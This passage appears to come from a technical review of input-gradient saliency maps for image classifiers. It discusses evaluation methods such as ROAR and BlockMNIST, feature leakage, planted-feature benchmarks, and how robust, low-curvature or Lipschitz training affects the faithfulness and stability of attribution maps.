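| Pixels kept | MNIST accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | STL-10 accuracy (%) |
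|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 78.6 | 63.3 | 60.2 |
| Highest gradient | 94.4 | 72.6 | 60.4 |
| Lowest gradient | 88.9 | 74.1 | 62.2 |
| Highest Integrated Gradients | 99.0 | 83.9 | 72.0 |
| Lowest Integrated Gradients | 97.0 | 79.5 | 60.7 |

ROAR uses only the "lowest" rows and counts high accuracy as failure, so both methods look worse than random on all three datasets. The "highest" rows lead to the opposite conclusion. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the pixels ranked highest by gradient and those ranked lowest both give higher accuracy than random pixels, which makes sense because a signed ranking puts influential pixels at both ends.

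DiffROAR ranks pixels by the absolute size of their gradients, which avoids the problem with signs but not the problem of redundancy. A new network trained on only the bottom 10 percent of pixels can still learn from pixels that the original didn't use. Much of the information in CIFAR-10 images is redundant, since a random tenth of the pixels was enough for 63 percent accuracy. Shah and colleagues acknowledge an extreme case in which every pixel is positive in one class and negative in the other, so any pixel reveals the label and every ranking scores zero.

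Redundancy alone can explain a score near zero more easily than a negative one, because it makes the bottom pixels as useful as the top ones but not more useful. Suppressors can produce a negative score. In the noisy example with the gradient (1, −1.6), the best classifier is right 80 percent of the time. A new classifier is right 50 percent of the time when given only the input with the larger gradient magnitude, and 69 percent when given only the other input. DiffROAR is therefore −19 points, even though the gradient describes the original classifier perfectly. Shah and colleagues didn't examine whether their ResNets use pixels in this way.

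The negative scores show that pixels with large gradients can be poor evidence about the label when separated from the rest of the image, but not that the original network could do without those pixels.

Cai and colleagues also tried a test that stays closer to the original network. They froze all but the last layer and retrained that layer on a tenth of the training images, with the pixels that had the largest absolute attributions removed. On ImageNet, a ResNet50 reached 27.7 percent accuracy when they used the gradient to choose which half of the pixels to remove, compared with 38.1 percent when they removed half at random. The pixels chosen by gradient therefore mattered to the network.

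Swin-T, a transformer, gave the opposite result. Removing the half of the pixels with the largest gradients left 49.2 percent accuracy, compared with 45.4 percent for random removal. The new training couldn't adapt the frozen layers to use redundant information, so redundancy is a less likely explanation here. But those layers still processed unnatural images, and some patterns of missing pixels may disrupt that processing more than others.

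### Digits with a decoy

Nobody knows for certain which pixels a network uses to classify real photographs. Shah and colleagues therefore built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which each image has two square blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The other contains a square crossed by lines, which is the same for both classes. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom.

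Ordinary networks classified 99.99 percent of test images correctly, and blanking out the decoy square almost never changed their predictions. Yet their gradients highlighted both the digit and the decoy.

A second dataset tested why gradients had highlighted the decoy. It used the same blocks but always put the digit at the top. Gradients of networks trained on this dataset highlighted the digit but not the decoy. The decoy had the same sharp lines in both datasets, so those lines alone can't explain its large gradients in the first. The datasets differed in whether digits ever appeared in the decoy's position.

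In this effect, which Shah and colleagues call feature leakage, the gradient for one image marks places where evidence appears in other images. They found it with other pairs of digits and with all ten digits. It also affected SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and three other attribution methods.

These networks learned where digits appear, though one might expect an image classifier to treat the top and bottom positions alike. When Shah and colleagues tested networks trained with the digit at the top on images with the digit at the bottom, accuracy fell to about 55 percent, barely above chance. Convolutional networks can use the edges of an image to detect position, and in images this small, a digit is always near an edge.

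### Why an ordinary network spreads its gradient

A simpler dataset makes leakage easy to calculate. Each input has ten coordinates. One of the first five is 1 or −1, and the other nine are zero. The label is the sign of the non-zero coordinate, so a classifier can get every case right by adding up the first five:

f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅

The gradient of this sum is 1 for each of the first five coordinates and 0 for the rest. It correctly excludes the five coordinates that never contain evidence, but because it is the same for every input, it can't show which of the others contains the evidence in a given input. Every linear classifier has this limitation. A neural network could do better because its gradient can vary with the input, but Shah and colleagues found that ordinary networks with 10,000 hidden units also gave the first five coordinates equal weight.

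Shah and colleagues proved a more general version in which each coordinate becomes a block of several numbers with a little noise. Like the square example from Bordt and colleagues, the theorem concerns infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer. If gradient descent converges on such a network, it reaches a classifier with the widest margin for a given total size of weights. According to the theorem, one such classifier has a loss gradient of equal length on every block where evidence can appear, and zero on the others. The theorem doesn't rule out other classifiers with the same margin, but the trained networks behaved as it describes.

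The proof also indicates why training favours the sum. Its classifier uses just two kinds of hidden unit, which add up all the possible positions and so are useful for every example. A classifier could instead use a separate detector for each position, but most of these would do nothing on any given example. For the ten-coordinate data, the summing classifier has a margin of 0.20. A classifier with separate detectors, which Shah and colleagues describe elsewhere in the paper, has a margin of only 0.03 for the same total size of weights.

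However, small changes to the input can flip the sign of the sum. Suppose someone can change each coordinate by up to 0.35. If the first coordinate is 1 and the next four are 0, lowering all five by 0.35 gives 0.65 and four copies of −0.35. Their sum is −0.75, so the classifier gets the label wrong.

A thresholded classifier is robust to this attack. It counts each coordinate only by the amount it exceeds 0.5 or falls below −0.5. In the original input, the first coordinate contributes 0.5 and the rest contribute nothing. The attack reduces the first contribution to 0.15 and leaves the rest at zero, so the label stays correct.

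| Classifier | Gradient on the first five coordinates | Original score | Score after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 | −0.75 |
| Threshold at 0.5 | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.15 |

The thresholded classifier's gradient highlights only the coordinate that determined the prediction, because small changes to the others have no effect. When Shah and colleagues trained their networks against changes of up to 0.35, the gradients also highlighted only the one coordinate with evidence.

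They couldn't prove that such training always leads to a thresholded classifier, but they conjectured that for changes of nearly 0.5, it leads to one with a threshold of one third. This conjecture is false for five coordinates. If the attacker changes each coordinate by 0.45, the true evidence exceeds the threshold by 0.22, but the amounts by which the other four exceed it add up to 0.47 in the wrong direction. A threshold of one half works for every change smaller than 0.5, so the general idea that such training leads to a thresholded classifier may still be right.

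### Is a gradient on the decoy a mistake?

In the summing classifier, the gradient on an empty coordinate is accurate. If the input is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), changing the second coordinate to −1 lowers the score from 1 to 0, as the gradient predicts. The gradient on the BlockMNIST decoy may be accurate in the same way. If a network is trained to find digits in either block, drawing part of a digit over the decoy will probably change its output.

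Shah and colleagues accept that this seems natural in hindsight. They object that people use saliency maps to find out which parts of the picture led to the prediction, and someone who sees the decoy highlighted will conclude that the square and its lines were important. This is a fair criticism of the maps as explanations of single cases, but it doesn't show that the gradient describes the network inaccurately. One could test whether it does by drawing faint parts of a digit on the decoy and comparing the change in the logit with the change predicted from the gradient.

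Another result suggests that the decoy itself affects the logits, even though blanking all of it almost never changed the predicted label. Occlusion, which covers small patches of an image and measures how much the output changes, also highlighted the decoy, so covering parts of the decoy must have changed the output.

Multiplying the gradient by the input would fix the five-coordinate case, because the result is zero wherever the input is zero. This works only because a zero input in that case means "no evidence". The decoy also has no evidence about the label, but its lines have nonzero values, and Integrated Gradients, which also multiplies by the input, still highlighted them.

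Leakage also can't fully explain the negative DiffROAR scores. Suppose we keep only one of the ten coordinates and train a new classifier. If we choose from the five with equal gradients, we keep the evidence a fifth of the time, and the classifier is right 60 percent of the time. If we choose from the other five, it is right 50 percent of the time, so DiffROAR is 10 points. If we keep five coordinates, DiffROAR rises to 50. Leakage makes the ranking less precise, but in this example the coordinates with large gradients are still more useful than those with small ones. The scores below zero on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10 need a further explanation, such as pixels that cancel noise.

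### Planted features

Since 2025, several groups have tested attributions by planting features in the data. But *XAI-Units* (2025) warns that attributions judged correct from the data alone may not match what a trained network uses, and argues for testing on handcrafted networks instead.

The benchmark in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), for example, could penalise an attribution map for describing the network correctly. It places circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books, and the network must identify the shape. Because the scenes don't predict the shape, the paper treats any attribution to them as "definitely an error". But a network might need the surrounding scene to separate a shape from the clutter behind it, as with a suppressor. Its gradient might also mark other places where shapes appear.

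Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, checked how their networks used the planted feature. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs in three settings. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80 percent of the dog pictures and 20 percent of the cat pictures. In another, it appeared on half of each, and in the last it never appeared. They measured performance by the probability that a network ranks a random picture of one animal correctly against a random picture of the other:

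| Watermarks in training | Tested with watermarks mostly on dogs | Tested with watermarks on half of each | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| On half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks in the top row did much worse when the watermark stopped predicting the animal, so they were clearly using it. The networks in the middle row did about equally well on all three tests.

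The attributions hardly reflected this difference. Clark and colleagues tested five methods, including Integrated Gradients, and measured the ratio of the average importance of the watermarked area to that of the whole image. This ratio was around 2 for test images with a watermark and around 1 for those without. The presence of a watermark explained 45 to 67 percent of the variation in this ratio, while whether watermarks had been evidence or random decoration in training explained only 2 or 3 percent.

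Clark and colleagues found that heatmaps can highlight watermarks even when there was no reason for a network to use them as evidence. They used the same heatmap method and settings as in the well-known story of the horse classifier whose heatmap exposed its reliance on a watermark. That classifier may well have relied on the watermark, but their result casts doubt on the heatmap as evidence that it did.

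High attribution isn't always an error in these cases either. Networks trained without watermarks did somewhat worse on pictures that had them, so the watermarks affected their outputs. Networks trained with watermarks on half of each class may have learned to subtract them from the image of the animal underneath. Clark and colleagues show that the maps can't separate evidence from other influences, but not that the maps are independent of the network.

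They didn't test the plain gradient, and part of their result may not apply to it. When they reversed the colour scale so that dark pixels had high values, and trained new networks, some methods gave the watermark less importance instead of more. We would expect this from methods that multiply by the pixel value, because the bright watermark now had low values. The plain gradient doesn't include this multiplication.

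Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, tested the plain gradient on two kinds of data and got very different results for each. They defined a feature's true importance as the change in the trained network's output when they altered that feature.

- For a table with three columns, they lowered one value at a time by a hundredth of its range. The gradient's similarity to the true importance was 0.98 out of 1, while no other method scored above 0.79.
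- For black-and-white silhouettes of birds, they deleted a whole part, such as a wing or the tail. On a measure where 0.5 is chance, the gradient scored 0.50 and Integrated Gradients scored 0.51.

The near-perfect result on the table is almost guaranteed because the steps were so small. Deleting a wing, by contrast, changes many pixels from 1 to 0 at once. LIME did best on the silhouettes, scoring 0.93. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute this to its first step, which divides the image into regions and so separates the bird from the background. LIME still did poorly at identifying which parts of the bird mattered.

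If gradients showed which features a network relies on, training it to have the right gradients might make it rely on the right features. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested this in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* with pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds. They added three shortcuts that partly predicted the type of clothing: a coloured square in the corner, the kind of background, and a tint over the whole image. Ordinary networks learned to use these shortcuts and lost accuracy on test images where the shortcuts were assigned at random.

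Dembinsky and colleagues then added penalties during training, either for gradients outside the clothing or for gradients that didn't match its outline. These penalties raised the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but they raised accuracy with random shortcuts by at most 1.6 points. Training on images that showed only the clothing raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points.

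The penalties therefore changed the maps more than they changed the networks' behaviour. As with the loan model's gender input, this can happen when the square in the corner comes in a few fixed colours, because a network can have a gradient of zero at each colour and still use the difference between them. To measure reliance without using gradients, Dembinsky and colleagues compared each network's accuracy on images containing only the clothing with its accuracy on images containing only the shortcut.

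## Does robust training make input gradients more informative?

Robust models usually have clearer saliency maps than ordinary ones. Their gradients show recognisable outlines of birds and cars, and following those gradients from a starting image can produce crude pictures of a chosen class. Researchers noticed this in the late 2010s, but didn't know why training a network to ignore small changes had this effect. In 2023, Srinivas and colleagues proposed that robust training removes most of a network's sensitivity to changes off the data manifold while preserving most of its sensitivity to changes along it.

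### Off-manifold noise and off-manifold gradients

Their first result connects a network's response to noise with the direction of its gradient. Add noise u to an input, where each coordinate of u is independent with mean 0 and variance σ². If the noise is small, the output f changes by about ∇f·u, and the average of the squared change is σ²‖∇f‖². If we keep only the off-manifold part of the noise, it interacts only with the off-manifold part of the gradient, so the average squared change is σ²‖∇f_off‖². As σ shrinks to zero, therefore,

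(mean squared change from off-manifold noise) / (mean squared change from all noise) → ‖∇f_off‖² / ‖∇f‖²

The warm logit of the thermometer classifier has gradient (3, 1), whose squared length is 10. The off-manifold part of this gradient, (1, −1), has a squared length of 2, so noise that makes the thermometers disagree causes 20 percent of the mean squared change in the logit.

This holds for any differentiable function, trained or not. Being robust to perturbations off the manifold and having a gradient that points along the manifold are therefore the same property, so one can't explain the other. To explain why a network has this property, we have to look at what training does.

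### Signal and distractor

A gradient along the data manifold can still highlight irrelevant parts of an image. Changing the grass behind a dog gives another realistic photograph, so the change is tangent to the manifold, but it doesn't affect whether the animal is a dog. Srinivas and colleagues therefore divide each image's pixels into a distractor and a signal. The distractor is the part whose distribution is the same for every class, such as the background. The signal is the rest, and they choose the division that makes the signal as small as possible.

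They then consider an ideal classifier, which gives the true probability of every class. Its log-probability gradient is

∇log pᵢ = ∇log p(x | i) − Σⱼ pⱼ ∇log p(x | j)

Each term on the right is a score, the gradient of a log-density, and lies along the data manifold. If the scores for all classes have the same entries on the distractor pixels, those entries cancel, just as a shared shift does, because the probabilities pⱼ sum to one. The gradient is then zero on the distractor and highlights only the signal.

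But the scores can differ on the distractor. A suppressor variable counts as a distractor under this definition because it has the same distribution for every class, yet the ideal classifier's gradient with respect to it isn't zero. The theorem requires the stronger assumption that the distractor carries no information about the class even when the signal is known.

Defining the ideal classifier's off-manifold gradient also requires a choice, because data on a manifold determine the true probabilities only on that manifold. Srinivas and colleagues define this gradient using a slightly noisy version of the data distribution, which covers the whole input space.

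### Why a uniform penalty has uneven effects

A penalty on the squared length of the gradient with weight λ adds λ‖∇f_on‖² + λ‖∇f_off‖² to the loss, so it penalizes all directions equally. Shrinking the tangent part makes the labels harder to fit, but the off-manifold part can shrink without this effect because fitting the labels does not require it.

We can see how this works in a linear model when the data lie near a manifold but not exactly on it. Suppose we fit the model by least squares with a penalty λw² on the slope w in each of two directions, and that both slopes would be 1 without the penalty. The data have variance 1 in the tangent direction and 0.001 in the off-manifold direction. In a direction with variance v, the fitted slope minimises v(w − 1)² + λw², so w = v/(v + λ).

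| Penalty λ | Slope along the manifold | Slope off the manifold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.0001 |

A weak penalty changes little, a moderate one removes almost nothing but the off-manifold slope, and a strong one also removes the slope the model needs. Srinivas and colleagues found a similar sequence in neural networks but say they have no rigorous proof that robust training produces it.

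### Experiments on photographs

They trained ResNet18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 with several robust training methods, including a penalty on the gradient, added noise and adversarial training, and varied the strength of each. To estimate the tangent directions, they used an autoencoder that compresses each image to 128 numbers. They then moved images by a fixed distance in random tangent or off-manifold directions and measured how much the outputs changed.

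They also compared the gradients with scores from diffusion models. A diffusion model contains a denoiser D, and (D(x) − x)/σ² estimates the score of the data with noise of size σ. They measured similarity with LPIPS, which compares two pictures by the activations they produce in another image classifier and tends to agree with human judgements.

The results on CIFAR-10 fell into three regimes:

- Weakly robust models were accurate but more sensitive off the manifold than along it, and their gradients looked little like the scores.
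- Models of intermediate robustness were still accurate. Their off-manifold sensitivity had fallen while their tangent sensitivity had hardly changed, and their gradients looked most like the scores.
- Excessively robust models had also lost sensitivity along the manifold. Their accuracy fell steeply, and their gradients looked less like the scores.

Accuracy and tangent sensitivity fell together, as the argument about penalties predicts. On ImageNet-64, a version of ImageNet with small images, similarity to the scores again rose with robustness and then fell along with accuracy. On full-size ImageNet, Srinivas and colleagues used existing robust models, none of them excessively robust, and found only the rise in similarity.

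A network can be more sensitive along the manifold than off it and still have a gradient that lies mostly off the manifold. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so the 128 tangent directions leave 2,944 off the manifold. If a network responded equally to steps of equal length in every direction, 96 percent of its gradient's squared length would be off the manifold. To bring that down to half, it would have to respond about 4.8 times as strongly to tangent steps. Even in the adversarially trained digit classifier measured by Bordt and colleagues, the off-manifold share was slightly more than half.

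The comparison with diffusion models has a more serious problem. For the main CIFAR-10 result, Srinivas and colleagues summed the logit gradients of all ten classes and compared the sum with the score for images in general. That sum is ten times the gradient of the mean logit, which a shared shift can change arbitrarily. The resemblance therefore appeared in a quantity that need not be related to the network's predictions. They got similar results with the predicted class's logit and the score for that class, but a shared shift can change that gradient too.

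They acknowledge that the score is only a proxy for the ideal classifier's gradient. The score for a class includes the distractor, which the ideal gradient should leave out. It would be better to compare the log-probability gradient with the diffusion-based estimate of its ideal value described earlier, because the shared shift and any background common to all classes would then cancel.

A test on digits avoids these problems because it doesn't rely on resemblance. Srinivas and colleagues placed the letter A above or below each MNIST digit, added noise to only the digit or only the letter, and compared the changes in the output. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and an adversarially trained one was much less sensitive to it. This agrees with the BlockMNIST experiments, in which adversarial training removed the decoy from the gradient,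 and with the explanation based on the thresholded classifier.

Many datasets have no such letter. In ordinary MNIST, the whole digit is signal. When a dataset has many varied classes, even the background can be informative, as in one that mixes photographs of nature with pictures of deep space. Srinivas and colleagues say that if everything in an image is signal, we can't expect even an ideal classifier's gradient to be easy to interpret.

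### What a limit on slope prevents

Robust training that uses only the loss doesn't prevent the same function of the input from being added to every logit. This shift leaves the probabilities unchanged even at adversarial inputs, so the adversarial loss doesn't change either. Penalizing the logits' gradients would discourage the shift. Differentiating the log-odds instead of the logits would make it harmless, because it cancels out.

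A bound on the length of an output's gradient limits how much the gradient can change off the manifold. If the gradient is never longer than K, and the predictions on real data fix its tangent part at length T, then the off-manifold part can't be longer than √(K² − T²), however the network is changed within that bound. This is because the squared lengths of the two parts add up to at most K².

In the biased loan model, T is 0.905. The altered gradient that hid the discrimination, (0.9, 400.1, −1000), has a length of about 1,077. If K were 1, the off-manifold part could be at most 0.43 long, and the most misleading gradient the bank could produce would be about (0.9, 0.24, −0.36), in which gender still has 60 percent of the total absolute weight. With K = 2, however, the bank could produce (0.9, 0.75, −1.62), in which tax has the largest weight, so the limit has to be close to T to be useful.

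1-Lipschitz networks have such a limit by design, since their output never changes by more than their input does. Serrurier (2022), in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, reports that when these networks are trained with a loss from optimal transport, their saliency maps are concentrated, contain little noise and agree well with human explanations on ImageNet.

Limiting curvature doesn't give the same protection. The bank's original and altered logits are both linear, so both have zero curvature. More generally, when data lie on a flat surface, the term that Anders and colleagues add is linear, so it doesn't change any second derivative.

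A curvature limit does help when the data is curved. Suppose the data lies on a circle of radius R, and let h be the difference between two classifiers' logits, which is zero on the circle and has outward slope s. A step of length t along the tangent ends about t²/(2R) outside the circle, so h rises by about st²/(2R), and its curvature along the tangent is s/R. If neither logit has curvature above L, then h has curvature at most 2L, so s can be at most 2LR. Flatter data has a larger R, so the limit allows a larger s.

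### What a limit on curvature prevents

Low curvature protects against a different attack, in which someone alters the input rather than the network. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, changed photographs almost imperceptibly so that their attribution maps matched those of other photographs. In one example, they made the map for a picture of a dog match the map for a picture of a cat. The network, VGG-16, still gave nearly the same output, and the attack worked on all six attribution methods they tried.

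They proved that when an input moves along a surface on which the output is constant, the direction of its gradient changes by at most the surface's largest curvature times the distance moved. ReLU units create sharp bends in these surfaces. Replacing each ReLU with the softplus function, log(1 + exp(βz))/β, rounds off the bends, and a smaller β makes them gentler.

Later work applied the same idea during training. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) found that weight decay, softplus units and a penalty on second derivatives each made maps more stable. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) proposed a version of softplus in which β is learned during training, with a penalty on large values of β.

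Even a useless gradient can easily be stable in this sense. Suppose a network's gradient is (1, 0, 0) at one input and (0, 1, 0) at a similar one, so the two gradients are 90 degrees apart. Adding 100x₃ to the output changes them to (1, 0, 100) and (0, 1, 100), which are less than one degree apart. If x₃ is always zero in real data, the predictions on that data stay the same. The gradient maps are now very stable, but they assign nearly all the importance to an input that never varies.

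Another objection to stability measures, raised in *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025), is that most of them largely ignore whether the output also changed. An attribution method can therefore score poorly for correctly reflecting a change in the network. On this view, steadier maps mean that the network is better behaved, while the gradient is as good a method as it was before.

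### Training for stable maps since 2025

Mehrpanah and colleagues explain why a larger learning rate makes maps more stable. Near the end of training, gradient descent with a large learning rate η can settle only where small changes to the weights have little effect on the output. For a squared-error loss, earlier work shows that a measure of this effect is at most 2/η, and other work shows that sensitivity to the weights limits sensitivity to the input. If the factor connecting the two sensitivities doesn't fall as η rises, doubling the learning rate halves the upper limit on the squared slope.

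Mehrpanah and colleagues describe this as control of curvature, but their approximation to curvature near convergence uses squared slopes. They compare it with an "explicit curvature" method that also penalises the squared gradient of the log-probability. Both methods should therefore give some of the protection against altered networks that a limit on slope provides, although they were not designed to do so.

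They tested the methods on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes, with a convolutional network (ResNet50) and a transformer (ViT-B/16). Sensitivity in this table measures how far a small adversarial change to the image could rotate the log-probability gradient. A value of 0 means no rotation, and 1.41 means a right angle.

| Training | ResNet50 accuracy (%) | ResNet50 sensitivity | ViT-B/16 accuracy (%) | ViT-B/16 sensitivity |
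|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77 | 0.61 | 67 | 0.11 |
| Larger learning rate | 83 | 0.10 | 73 | 0.07 |
| Penalty on the gradient | 84 | 0.11 | 74 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 78 | 0.21 | 68 | 0.08 |
| Softplus units from the start | 75 | 0.10 | 63 | 0.07 |
| Softplus units swapped in after training | 10 | 0.00 | 59 | 0.06 |

The larger learning rate did about as well as the gradient penalty, which is much slower. The transformer's final layer had to keep a smaller learning rate for training to remain stable.

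Results on smaller images were mixed. On CIFAR-10, the larger learning rate lowered ResNet18's sensitivity from 0.35 to 0.24, but adversarial training lowered it further, to 0.18, and the gradient penalty raised it to 0.57. On STL10, which has little training data, the larger learning rate helped a ResNet34 but barely helped a small transformer. The theory assumes plain stochastic gradient descent, so it may not apply to models trained with Adam. Mehrpanah and colleagues haven't yet tested full ImageNet or pretrained transformers.

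Other recent work explains why adversarial training makes saliency maps sparse. If an attacker can change every input coordinate by up to ε, a linear score can change by at most ε times the sum of its absolute weights, so training against this attacker penalises that sum. In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer and a variant of adversarial training. As the network and dataset grow and ε shrinks at suitable rates, training selects an ideal classifier that minimises the average sum of absolute gradient entries plus a measure of complexity.

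Their theorem doesn't prove the off-manifold argument, because it assumes that data can occur everywhere in the input space. With cross-entropy loss, that assumption leaves at most one ideal classifier, so there are no alternatives to select from. Losses such as absolute error do leave alternatives, in regions where both classes are equally likely.

In experiments by Lunk and colleagues, adversarial training with a small limit ε on the attacker's change to each coordinate made gradients sparser on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with little loss of accuracy. Limiting the total length of the change instead did not make them sparser. A sparse gradient map can therefore reflect the kind of attack the developers chose for training.

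In the loan model, keeping the same decisions requires the weight on income plus 0.4 times the weight on tax to equal 0.1. Minimizing the sum of squared weights gives 0.086 for income and 0.034 for tax, the same as tangent projection. Minimizing the sum of absolute weights gives 0.1 for income and 0 for tax. We can't determine from the data which is right. Robust training replaces an accidental off-manifold gradient with one that follows from the chosen penalty. Unlike tangent projection, it also changes how the network behaves, so the gradient describes a sensitivity the network actually has.

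### Explaining a different network

A robust model's input gradients don't explain the predictions of the ordinary model it replaces. The two models can give the same label for different reasons, and robust training changes much more than the gradients. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) studies the set of inputs that a network classifies as examples of a concept, and finds that this set has fewer dimensions in more robust networks.

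The simplest reply is to deploy the robust model, so that people explain the same model they use. This works for someone still choosing how to train a network, but not for an auditor who has to explain a model already in use.

Smoothing an existing model only for the explanation doesn't avoid the problem. SmoothGrad gives the gradient of a network whose output is averaged over noisy inputs, and swapping in softplus units gives the gradient of yet another network. That network can behave very differently from the original. The altered ResNet50 in the last row of the table above had perfectly stable maps but was right only 10 percent of the time, which is chance for ten classes. Dombrowski and colleagues used softplus only for the maps and kept the original network for predictions, so the accuracy of those predictions would not have revealed such a failure. Anyone using this method should check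 that the smoothed network still makes the same predictions.

### Clear maps and faithful maps

Another objection is that a map can resemble the image without being informative about the network, since even a random tangent vector looks structured. *Persistent Classification* (2024) calls visual evidence of alignment with the manifold "often subjective" and instead measures how much of the gradient is tangent to the manifold. This is more precise, but it measures the gradient's direction, not whether the highlighted pixels matter to the prediction.

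Bhusal and colleagues measured clarity and faithfulness on the same networks. To test faithfulness, they removed the pixels that a map ranked highest and gave the map a higher score if the network's performance fell faster.

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary → adversarial (%) | Sparsity of gradient | Faithfulness of gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 89.9 → 79.9 | 0.54 → 0.74 | 0.22 → 0.21 |
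| CIFAR-10 | 90.9 → 80.5 | 0.49 → 0.68 | 0.20 → 0.23 |
| Imagenette | 96.3 → 70.8 | 0.51 → 0.53 | 0.13 → 0.13 |

They also showed 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision maps for FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 images, and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that a map gave reason to trust the classification. Ratings rose from 2.02 for ordinary networks to 3.08 for adversarially trained ones. Faithfulness on those two datasets had hardly changed and the networks had become about ten points less accurate, so people's trust evidently depended on how the maps looked.

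The faithfulness scores don't establish whether robust training makes gradients more informative, because a robust network's output may change less when pixels are removed, however good its map is. Tests where we know which part of the image matters, such as the digits with an added letter, are better evidence, and robust training did help in those tests.

Bhusal and colleagues report that adversarial training made maps steadier when noise was added to the image, but worse in that they changed more relative to the change in the logits. This may be partly because a robust network's logits change less, so the same change in the map looks larger by comparison. Blurring the activations in an early layer during adversarial training reduced the problem and kept most of the maps' sparsity. In a side-by-side comparison, 58 percent of the students found the resulting maps the easiest to understand,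 compared with 27 percent for maps from adversarial training alone.

Robust training doesn't always reduce accuracy. On Imagenette, adversarial training lowered accuracy by 25 points for Bhusal and colleagues, while Mehrpanah and colleagues saw no loss from it and gained six points from a larger learning rate. But their ordinary ResNet50 was only 77 percent accurate, compared with 96 percent for Bhusal and colleagues' ordinary network, so it had more room to improve. For a network that is already well trained, the best target is the intermediate regime that Srinivas and colleagues found. Developers can find it by increasing the strength of robust training until accuracy on held-out data starts to fall.
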